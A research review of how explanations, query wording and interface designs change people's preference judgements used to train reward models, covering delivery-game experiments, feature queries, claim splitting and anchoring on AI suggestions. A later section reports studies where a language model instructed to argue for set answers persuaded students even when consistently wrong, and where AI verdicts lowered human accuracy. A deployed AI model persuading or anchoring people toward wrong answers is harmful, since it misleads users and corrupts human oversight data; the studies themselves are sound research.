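The participants learned a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Each move takes away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins add a point and roadblocks take one away. Participants learned these values by driving the van, then chose one clip from each pair they were shown. In one of the four experiments, they learned the judging rule in this game but were tested on it in a new one.

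The table gives the share of answers that matched the rule the researchers were aiming for, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity beside each clip | Higher partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Lower regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the rule | Higher partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
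| | Lower regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then tested them in a new game | Higher partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Lower regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Higher partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Lower regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched people's choices better than partial return did. Without prompting, people seem to judge the driving more than the score so far. So even if partial return matched only about 50% of their choices, that doesn't mean they were guessing.

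### Showing people the number

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return while they chose between clips, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs by answering "Which shows better behavior?" Nobody told the first two groups to use the number they saw. Everyone had already seen both quantities while learning the game, so the groups differed mainly in which one, if either, they could see while choosing.

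Both displays moved people's choices towards the number shown (p < 0.01). Even so, about a quarter of the answers went against it.

The groups may not have judged equally hard pairs. One clip ended early, because the van had reached a sheep or the destination, in about 46% of the partial-return group's pairs, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. If the published shares cover all the pairs, some of the increase may come from this difference. The researchers also lost the records of the people they excluded, so the number excluded is unknown.

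A real robot couldn't show this display, because the display requires the reward that the robot is meant to learn, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Training people to use a rule

The second experiment used no hidden information. Ten people learned to work out partial return, ten learned to work out regret, and ten had no such training. The trained participants practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12. The researchers also told them how not to choose. For instance, they told the partial-return group not to pick a path because it looked promising for later. Everyone then judged 50 pairs, and the three groups saw the same set of pairs.

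Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model better (p < 0.01). But the trained groups also answered different questions from the control group, which was asked "Which path do you prefer?". The partial-return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", and the regret group had to say which had the highest "biggest possible final score". Both of these questions are closer to arithmetic problems than to preference queries.

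Training people in partial return didn't produce a good reward model, even though their answers fitted the rule. The researchers learned rewards from random portions of the answers and counted how often the resulting driving was nearly optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best scores 1. Training people in regret made nearly optimal driving more common, but the rewards learned after training in partial return often failed to produce it.

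The main reason seems to be the choice of pairs. In 428 of the 500 pairs, both clips had three moves. If an algorithm adds 2 points to every move, both clips gain 6 and every answer about those pairs still fits. But a move that should lose 1 point now gains 1, so the van scores highest by driving around forever. Clips of different lengths would expose the mistake. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, partial return produced good driving more often. People can answer exactly as the algorithm assumes and still teach it little if the pairs leave out something it needs.

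### Training that didn't carry over

An engineer training annotators usually doesn't know the reward in advance, so any rule they learn has to carry over to a new task. In the third experiment, people learned a rule with the delivery van and then used it in a space game with different points. Each group again had ten people.

Training in partial return carried over to people's choices (p < 0.01), but training in regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect fatigue. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. They rated their own skill at working out the quantity at 4.6, compared with 6.0. Regret also left less room for improvement, because nearly 73% of the control group's answers already matched it.

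Regret training still led to nearly optimal driving more often, which is puzzling if it didn't change how well people's choices fitted the model. The improvement may be chance, since the researchers judged the learning results from graphs, without a statistical test. An overall measure of fit could also hide changes in which pairs people got right.

The ratings suggest that a rule people find sensible may still be hard to apply. Participants trained in regret agreed with their rule more than those trained in partial return (6.6 versus 4.8 out of 7). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching regret through intuition instead of calculation, since people already lean towards it, but haven't tried this.

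### Changing only the question

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing the effect of adding a sentence to a preference query. Each group had nine people, and all groups had the same preparation and judged the same pairs. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The second group's question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", was meant to encourage partial return. The third group's question, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", was meant to encourage regret.

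Asking about immediate outcomes raised the share of answers that matched partial return by about 10 percentage points, less than half the increase from training. The change in fit was significant (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no significant effect (p = 0.685), and slightly fewer answers matched regret than in the control group. This wording may make little difference to people who already judge the quality of the driving.

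Both reworded questions led to nearly optimal driving more often than the neutral one. The pairs were the same, and the researchers interpreted the control and reworded answers with the same preference model, so the improvement, if real, must come from the answers. This is an advantage over the coffee study, where an explanation changed the pairs and the interpretation as well as the message.

The 10-point increase is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the tests treat every answer as independent. The roughly 440 answers in each group came from only nine people, so one unusual person could affect about 50 of them. If stable differences between people accounted for just 5% of the variation in whether answers match the rule, the answers in each group would carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. By a rough calculation, the 10-point increase would then have a p-value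 near 0.09. The 22-point increase from partial-return training would remain clear, but the 7-point increase from regret training would not.

The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or choosing a clip that ended at a sheep over one that didn't. They removed 19 of the 49 recruits in the main training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. The wording results therefore come from the minority who understood a fairly simple game well enough to pass, and may not apply to a household user who gets one sentence of explanation and no test.

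### A question that moved people the wrong way

A follow-up added tunnels that drop the van at another, randomly chosen tunnel. Entering one is a good gamble only when the destination is far away. Suppose two vans sensibly enter the same tunnel, and one comes out beside the destination and the other far from it. Both get the same regret score because the decision was the same. A third measure, *change in expected return*, gives the lucky van a better score because it also counts where each van ended up.

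Each group of ten people read one of three questions. The neutral question and the one about decision-making stayed the same. The new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up. Neither the new question (p = 0.876) nor the one about decision-making (p = 0.412) significantly improved the fit to its intended model.

The new question made choices fit the regret model significantly better, although the researchers had intended it to make them fit a different model. The main text reports p < 0.05 and the appendix p < 0.01. This could be a chance finding, since it is one of several comparisons and the analysis again counts answers instead of people. If the effect is real, a designer could change people's answers and then interpret them with the wrong formula.

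Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the wordings for the fourth experiment by proposing several and voting on them. That is a reasonable start, but a vote may not pick the most helpful wording, since the specialists in Rosenthal's work failed to predict which information would help most. People may also interpret the same wording differently, as they did with "Focus on this feature" in the coffee study.

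One possible remedy is to ask more than one question and interpret each set of answers with its own model. In the researchers' lottery example, an algorithm learns from partial return that winning is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a poor decision. Asking about both would keep the two judgements separate but require more questions.

### Did people's goals stay the same?

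Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people turn a reward into a choice without changing the reward itself. In the driving example, a person can switch from A to B while still valuing coins and moves as before. The experiments show that people can apply one set of values in different ways. But the researchers supplied those values, so the wording had no personal goals to change.

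They also consider whether the methods simply taught people the game better. They argue that a group with a better grasp of the rewards should fit both preference models best, and no group did. This rules out better understanding as the whole explanation. It could still explain some of the benefit, because the group trained in regret and the group that read the question about decision-making each fitted both models better than the control group. The exclusions in the main training experiment also suggest this, since only one of the 11 people trained in regret failed the checks, compared with nine of 19 in the control group.

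People also followed rules that they only partly accepted. After the main training experiment, people trained in partial return rated how often they had agreed that a higher score so far made a path better, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Their average rating was 4.2, but their answers about the paths matched that rule about three-quarters of the time. An algorithm could learn the game's points from these answers because it was given the rule people had applied. If it treated the same answers as what people would choose for themselves, it would be wrong about some of them.

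Telling people why a system is asking could have a similar effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a machine, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Someone who learns that a household robot is uncertain how far to stay from people might choose the most cautious path to teach the robot, even if she would be happy for it to pass closer.

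## Does it work better to ask people about features or to break options into parts?

With an attention-directing explanation, the system picks the feature people should look at. Designers have also tried asking people which features mattered to them, rearranging the options to make differences easier to see, and showing people what the system has inferred so far. Most of these methods have helped in at least one study, though they often took more time or effort, and none of the studies compared its method with an explanation. Asking about features produced driving that people preferred, but only ten people took part, and they answered an extra question about each pair. A larger test found that breaking texts into parts raised agreement with existing labels by about five percentage points.

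### Asking which feature drove the choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two ways for a simulated car to drive, then asked which feature was most responsible for their preference. The reward had seven features, including the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

The robot needs a second formula to learn from this answer. It multiplies each feature's weight by the size of the difference between the paths, and assumes that people usually name the feature with the largest result. For features where more is better, the formula is:

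P(names feature 1) = e^(b × w₁ × |d₁|) / (e^(b × w₁ × |d₁|) + e^(b × w₂ × |d₂|) + …)

Here w₁ is the feature's weight, |d₁| is the size of the difference, and b is how reliably people name the largest contribution. If b is zero, people name features at random and the robot learns nothing from the extra question.

This answer contains information about trade-offs, which an explained query can lose. For example, the two coffee users both give distance to the person a weight of 0.8, but they give distance to the laptop weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Path A is ahead by 2 on the laptop, and path B is ahead by 1 on the person. If the robot asks which feature mattered most, and b is 1, the user with the lower laptop weight names the laptop 40% of the time and the other user names it 60%. If the robot initially considers the two users equally likely, a click on A raises the probability of the higher laptop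 weight from 50% to 60%, and naming the laptop as well raises it to 69%.

The calculation treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known. It therefore allows for someone clicking on B and then naming the laptop, even though the laptop favours A. Basu and colleagues accepted this so that a person who picks the wrong path can still identify the main feature. They mention a stricter alternative, which would assume that people name only features that fit their choice.

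In the main study, ten participants with no assigned goals answered 20 questions with the extra feature question and 20 without it. The researchers learned a reward from each set of answers, then showed participants how the car would drive under each reward in ten new situations. Participants chose the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This test is more natural than the coffee study's because people judged the result by their own standards. But both methods used the same number of pairs, so the one with feature questions had twice as many answers to learn from. The study doesn't show which method teaches more in the same amount of time.

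The extra question may also have helped people compare the paths. From a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues estimated that if two paths differed by 0.5 in reward, people would choose the one their own weights favoured 69% of the time without feature questions and 94% with them. However, the robot picked different pairs for the two methods. The pairs that came with feature questions differed on only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare.

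Participants in the main study could skip the feature question when they were unsure. Skipping helped in simulations, but teaching the robot to expect skips made it learn much less. In one simulated case, the probability it gave the true weights fell from 0.016 to 0.003. The model of people that included skips was more realistic, but it seems to have worked badly with the robot's rule for choosing pairs.

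Feature questions also assume that people know why they made a choice, which the choice-blindness experiment gives reason to doubt.

### Comparing every feature, or describing the important ones

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, collected two further kinds of answer. For one, people chose between two mushrooms and then said which had the better colour, the better size and so on. The learner then gave equal weight to predicting the overall choices and the feature choices.

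In the other kind of answer, people described the features that mattered in their own words. The learner treated any feature they left out as irrelevant to that choice. It then made new training examples by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the same winner. If a person mentions one of six features and the options differ on all six, the other five can be swapped in 31 ways, so one answer becomes 32 examples.

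This saves a lot of questions if people mention everything that matters, but it can create false answers if they mention only the main reason. Suppose path B is better than path A by 0.8 because of the person, 0.6 because of the laptop and 0.6 because of the mug's tilt. The user picks B and mentions only the person. If the learner swaps the other two features between the paths, B is ahead by 0.8 on the person but behind by 1.2 on the rest, so the user would now prefer A, but the learner still records B as the winner. The robot in the coffee study similarly gave unnamed features no influence, but here the user decides which features to name.

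Peng and colleagues tested these questions on 36 people, who each judged 30 pairs of mushrooms using assigned rewards. Twelve people only chose between mushrooms, 12 also compared every feature, and 12 did both and also described the important features. The answers that included descriptions produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03) than people who only chose between mushrooms. The group that gave descriptions showed no significant increase on any of these measures. The researchers conclude that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. But they also say this group did both, so it is odd that the extra work had no significant effect. With only 12 different people in each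 group, chance differences between the groups could explain the result.

The participants could also look up which features mattered in the reward they were assigned. People with their own goals would have to work out which features matter to them, and might leave more of them out.

In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) proposed asking users to mark the steps in each path that decided their choice, instead of asking them about features. This avoids having to explain the robot's features to them. The method sped up learning, but Karalus tested it only on simulated users.

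### Breaking texts into claims

Long texts rarely come with a short list of features to ask about. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to split two chatbot responses into short claims, then showed them side by side. For example, a sentence about an actor's career became separate claims about acting, writing two short films and directing them. A second model scored each claim's relevance to the user's question, and the interface showed less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines, each labelled with a keyword, connected similar claims in the two responses. Annotators could still read the original texts.

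The researchers recruited 160 people, who each judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the existing labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one (p = 0.029). They also took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with the new interface. Each additional matching answer therefore takes more than six minutes of extra work, which costs about £1.30 at the study's rate of pay.

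The labels came from HH-RLHF, and Wu's participants matched that dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. A gain in agreement could mean that people noticed more, or that the interface moved them towards a more common opinion. The study used only ten pairs. The researchers had removed short responses, pairs with very different lengths and topics that needed specialist knowledge, so the result may not hold for other texts.

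The interface seemed to help most when people were unsure. When Shi and colleagues excluded the highest confidence ratings, 138 participants remained and the advantage grew to 6.4 points (p = 0.006). But people gave these ratings after using the interface, which may have changed their confidence, so the uncertain answers from the two interfaces may not be comparable. In their comments, many participants preferred the claims for complicated questions and the plain texts for simple ones.

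A smaller study of 36 people tested which part of the interface helped. Answers matched the labels 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63% without the grey shading. Each version received 108 answers, so the full version had one more matching answer than the version without lines and four more than the version without shading. These differences are too small to show that either part improves accuracy.

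Splitting a text also makes some qualities harder to judge. Shi and colleagues say the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might not read the text as a whole. The system still directs readers' attention, because a model decides which claims to fade.

### What happens when highlights are poor

Experiments on highlighting have found that the quality of such choices matters. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to classify texts, for example by deciding whether a research abstract described a study of people over 60 or whether a product review was about a book. The researchers varied the share of documents with useful highlights from none to all, and told workers only that the highlights might help.

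Highlighting reduced the effort of classifying texts but did not make the answers more accurate, and poor highlights could make them less accurate. The researchers counted a highlight as poor if it gave no useful information or could lead someone to the wrong answer.

Ramírez and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. In one, highlighting the fields that people had to copy from a form improved accuracy. In the other, highlighting relevant paragraphs in privacy policies saved time without changing accuracy. The results may differ because finding the right field is a large part of copying a form, whereas classifying a text also takes judgement.

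These results are only a rough guide to comparing robot paths, where there are no highlighted passages and often no right answer. They still suggest that a robot that names the wrong feature might get worse answers than one that names none.

### Letting people choose what to compare

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people choose which behaviours to compare. Their interface shows a circular chart of the robot's attempts at a task, with similar ones grouped together. The user selects two groups, watches the videos, moves or removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. Grey lines suggest comparisons the system is unsure about, and coloured lines show those already made. The chart leaves out the system's predicted rewards so they don't influence the user.

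A single answer produces several preferences, so the number of preferences can rise much faster than the number of answers. For example, if one group has eight videos and the other has five, the system turns the answer into eight pairs.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right, spending 21 minutes with a group interface and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise one. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of its preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robot's average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the researchers don't claim a statistically significant difference. Groups led to better behaviour in seven of the ten sessions. If each interface were equally likely to do better in a session, groups would still win at least seven of ten about 17% of the time.

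Participants generally found the group interface more efficient but more mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for trained users who can concentrate, and when the chart shows fewer than 200 attempts at once.

Their simulations suggest that choosing the comparisons may matter more than grouping them. When every method used the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the algorithm led to worse behaviour than ordinary pairs (p = 0.035). Groups chosen by a simulated user did somewhat better than pairs, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.078).

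A robot learning to walk shows why the choice of comparisons could matter. At first the robot mostly falls over. If the user only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. A user who can look through all the attempts might also find one where the robot crawls forward, and prefer that to one where it lies still. But the simulated user had an unrealistic advantage, because it used the true rewards to find comparisons covering the whole range from bad to good.

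### Showing what the robot has learned

People can also teach more efficiently if they know what the robot has already learned. The method in *Here's What I've Learned* adds this to the rule for choosing questions:

value of a question = information gain + λ × how well the person can tell what the robot knows

The second part comes from a model of how people interpret questions, and the designer sets its weight with λ. Suppose a robot has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might pair a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. The robot would appear unsure about stacking too. In a more revealing question, both paths would stack the dishes and only the height would differ. As the robot learns more, it gains less from each answer, so the rule increasingly favours revealing questions.

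In a study with a real robot arm, ten people answered eight questions per task with each method. They found the questions easier when the questions were also meant to be revealing (p < 0.01), but rated the robot's final behaviour about the same (p = 0.233).

The benefits were clearer in a second study of ten people. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this when the robot asked revealing questions, but not when it chose questions only for information. In another task, people could stop teaching when they thought the robot was ready. The robot usually needed two to four questions, but people stopped after about six when the questions were revealing and answered all 12 when they were purely informative.

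Some participants didn't know what to focus on when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. The researchers had expected them to choose based on which they cared about more. The researchers suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when gathering information, though the answers can't show how people balance two preferences.

### Inferences that people can edit

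In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) put the system's inferences into sentences that people could correct. A language model first listed reasons for choosing between many pairs of options, then condensed them into ten features. For films, these included emotional depth and humour. After each choice, the screen showed what the system had inferred about three features on which the options differed strongly. One group could keep or remove each inference, another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love", and a third saw no inferences.

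The study had 450 participants for moral dilemmas and 449 for films, and each made 20 choices. The researchers measured how well the system predicted choices it had not learned from. The table shows how many percentage points the edits added to its accuracy.

| What people could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change it on a five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

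The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. Even without edits, the ten named features predicted choices better than ten random combinations of the underlying data, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. However, combinations found by a standard statistical method did about as well as the named features for films and only somewhat worse for dilemmas. Much of the gain may therefore come from picking out the main differences between options, which doesn't require names. The names are useful mainly because they let people check and correct the system.

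People's approval was a poor guide to whether their corrections had worked. For films, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that included their decisions to keep or remove inferences, even though those decisions didn't improve predictions. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because Wojtowicz and colleagues refitted the models with better settings before measuring accuracy, whereas participants judged the versions produced during the session. People may also accept a displayed inference without much thought because it suggests an answer.

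### How the methods compare

These studies used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared directly.

| Method | Who picks the features | Added effort | Measured gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the query | The robot | None; people reported less workload | Better learned paths | The study also changed the pairs and the interpretation |
| Asking which feature mattered most | The person, from the robot's features | One more answer per pair | People chose the resulting driving 74% of the time | People may not know what drove their choice |
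| Comparing every feature | The designer | Harder, slower and more frustrating | Faster learning in simulations | The work grows with the number of features |
| Describing the important features | The person | No significant increase found | More accurate rewards | The learner treats unmentioned features as irrelevant |
| Splitting texts into claims | A language model picks the claims | 18 seconds per pair | 4.7 points more agreement with existing labels | People may miss tone and coherence |
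| Highlighting text | Other people or a model | None; it reduced effort | No gain in accuracy | Poor highlights can lower accuracy |
| Comparing groups | The person picks behaviours, not features | More mental effort | Average reward of 1,043 against 648, not significant | Users need training |
| Asking revealing questions | The robot | None; the questions felt easier | People stopped after about six questions instead of 12 | No detectable improvement in the learned behaviour |
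| Editing inferences | A language model suggests them and the person corrects them | Checking three statements per choice | From −0.7 to +4.5 points of accuracy | People may approve of edits that don't help |

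## When do people follow the explanation instead of their own judgement?

People often adopt an answer that a system suggests, even when it is wrong and they would have done better alone. This influence of a suggestion on a person's judgement is called anchoring. Adding reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing, especially to people who know little about the subject. Nearly all the evidence for anchoring comes from messages that give an answer. An instruction such as "Please focus on the distance to the laptop" doesn't give one, although it may still hint at one.

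### An early experiment with explained predictions

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked 36 online workers to judge whether people in a US census database earned more than $80,000 a year. The workers saw details such as age, occupation and education. A simple statistical model learned from each answer and chose the next person to ask about.

Twelve workers judged unaided. Another 12 saw the model's prediction and said whether it was correct. The last 12 also saw a bar chart showing which five features had most affected the prediction, and in which direction. The chart named features, as an attention-directing explanation does, but it presented them as evidence for an answer.

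Each worker answered 20 questions from a model that had barely started learning and 20 from one that had learned from 200 correct answers.

| What workers saw | Agreed with the early model | Agreed with the late model | Accuracy, early | Accuracy, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 55.0% | 47.9% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Prediction | 58.3% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Prediction and chart | 62.9% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 55.0% |

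Workers who saw the prediction and chart agreed with the model more than unaided workers did, by 8 points early on and 12 points later, but their accuracy was not significantly different. One likely reason is that the queries were about the people for whom the model's predictions were least certain, with estimated probabilities close to 50%. Following those predictions would help about as often as it hurt. A robot that asks about its most uncertain feature is in a similar position, so any answer it suggested would be a poor guide.

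In an early draft of the work, the overall difference in agreement was only just significant (p = 0.049). The published analysis looks at which workers were influenced, using 20 practice questions to measure how much each one knew. Compared with showing the prediction alone, showing the chart made knowledgeable workers more accurate and the others less accurate (p = 0.03). The less knowledgeable workers were also more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Each group had 12 people, so this result depends on about six knowledgeable and six less knowledgeable workers per group.

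Explanations also raised workload in the published analysis, but only for workers with some experience of AI. The early draft had reported a lower workload. In the coffee study, the explanation lowered workload, perhaps because it was two sentences that narrowed the task, while the chart gave workers something extra to check.

### Separating correct help from wrong help

A message can improve people's answers to some questions and worsen their answers to others, leaving average accuracy unchanged. More recent studies therefore report the two cases separately.

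Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked people to fact-check sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed each group of about 72 people different parts of this output. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while people working alone judged 67.3% correctly.

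People who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but significantly reduced accuracy when it was wrong. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45% when the verdict was wrong. Overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly different from working alone, because the large gain and the large loss offset each other.

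A wrong verdict did no significant harm when shown alone, but it did when the researchers added either the reasoning and evidence or a confidence score. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on its predictions but did not make people more accurate on average. When the explanations were persuasive, fewer people outperformed the model.

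Offering people several answers may not be safer than offering one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which its confidence was low, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but nearly all of the clear benefit came from questions the model had answered correctly.

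*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. One form of help offered up to three answers in random order, each with a reason. Another split the task into smaller questions, many already answered by a model. The researchers combined three people's answers by vote, and these groups corrected far fewer of the model's errors with either form of help.

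| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0%, not significant |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% |
| Two likely answers (Xu and colleagues) | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points, not significant |
| Up to three answers (Shi, Christ and colleagues) | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
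| Partly completed subtasks (Shi, Christ and colleagues) | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Listing the correct answer among the alternatives did little to prevent this. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was correct, people who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time in one set of deception tasks and 16% in a set about values. They didn't know which answer was ranked first, so they weren't just deferring to the model's ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a better argument, or it may have been a mistake that people also find tempting.

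Shi, Christ and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The fact-checking experiment gives stronger evidence that the help itself caused harm, because its groups worked in parallel and each participant was in only one group.

### Why people miss a wrong suggestion

Some errors are much easier to spot than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. People caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

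People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused.

When a robot names the wrong feature, the error is hard for a user to catch. For example, the robot might say it is uncertain about the laptop when it is actually uncertain about the person. A user can check a copied figure against the table beside it, but nothing on the screen would reveal this error. To notice it, she would have to know what her demonstrations had left unclear.

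People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students discussed science and logic questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

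The conversations also made students more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, the last question was one each student had been unsure about. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. An argument lasting up to five minutes influences people much more than one sentence before a query. But users answering preference queries also get no feedback, because no one can tell them afterwards that their preference was incorrect.

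### Agreement can come from shared mistakes

Agreement between annotators is a better sign of quality when they make their mistakes independently, and showing everyone the same suggestion can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently right 70% of the time. They agree 58% of the time, because both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. Now both see a suggestion that is right 60% of the time. Each adopts it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise answers as before.

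| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's accuracy | 70% | 62% |
| Agreement between two people | 58% | 84% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 84% | 61% |

The answers look more reliable even though they have become worse. Voting no longer helps, because when the suggestion is wrong, most of the five voters usually adopt it. A single user who answers the same question twice after the same suggestion would also look more consistent.

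Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a similar rise in agreement on a subjective task. They had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community conversations, including many about vaccine decisions. Five people labelled each quotation. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had chosen. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, a majority chose 81–87% of them. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

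Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators didn't work faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as before, so those checks would not have detected the suggestions' influence.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The annotators found 19 quotations in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they had the suggestions, but only four without them. GPT-4 seemed much better at the task when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against people who had seen its labels. Its average F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

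Some of this change may be improvement, since the themes were open to interpretation and GPT-4's suggestions may have included some that people had missed. Greater agreement can't show whether they did, because agreement would also rise if people copied GPT-4's mistakes. Comparison with a group that never sees the suggestions helps, but any differences still need checking when there is no clear right answer.

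### Messages that name a feature but give no answer

In the first coffee example, a message that named the laptop lowered accuracy but left agreement at 61%. Such a message can also raise agreement if the paths differ more on the named feature. Suppose the weights are still 1 for the laptop and 2 for the person, but path A is ahead by 3 on distance to the laptop and path B is ahead by 2 on distance to the person. Two people who weigh both features each choose B, the better path, 73% of the time. If the message leads both to consider only the laptop, each chooses A 95% of the time, so agreement rises to 91% and accuracy falls to 5%.

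The robot in the coffee study would allow for this, but the same clicks would be misleading in a dataset that recorded them as overall preferences. So it matters whether the message stays with the answer when someone else uses the data.

We don't know whether real people respond this strongly. None of the experiments above compares a message that names a feature with one that suggests an answer. The closest comparison is between the fact-checkers who saw only quotations and those who also saw a verdict. It suggests that withholding the answer removes much of the danger, but there are two reasons to be careful about applying this result to preference queries.

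Quotations give people new information about the question, while a feature name only tells them where to look. Jain and colleagues also classified the help as right or wrong by a verdict that people in the quotation group never saw. Good quotations can accompany a bad verdict, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that people can cope with misleading quotations. When a robot names the wrong feature, by contrast, the user is shown the wrong information itself.

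The fixed-pair experiment proposed earlier could compare the two kinds of message directly if some people saw a suggested answer instead of a named feature. A suggested answer can mislead people when it is wrong, and a named feature can mislead them when the path that is better on that feature is worse overall. Reporting accuracy separately for these pairs would show whether naming a feature is safer than suggesting an answer or leads to the same mistakes less openly.

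### What the choice of feature implies

Even when the explanation doesn't suggest an answer, a user may reasonably wonder why the robot mentioned the laptop. She might decide that the laptop is important and give it more weight than she otherwise would, or she might decide that the robot has been getting too close to it and choose the path that stays farther away.

Some participants in the demonstration study read a direction into the request and thought they should keep the mug as far away as possible.

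The income experiment shows that a display can also change which features people discuss. Workers who saw only a prediction wrote almost entirely about the features they thought should decide it. Of the 12 who saw the chart, nine commented on the features or weights it displayed, often with surprise and without accepting everything it implied. One was "not sure why females would be rated negatively". The chart also showed the direction of each feature's effect, which a plain request to focus on a feature does not.

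Wording could make the hint stronger or weaker. "How close the mug gets to the laptop" sounds like a warning, while "the distance between the mug and the laptop" is more neutral. A robot could also say that it doesn't know whether the distance matters to the user. These are guesses, and the delivery-game experiments showed that guesses about wording can fail.

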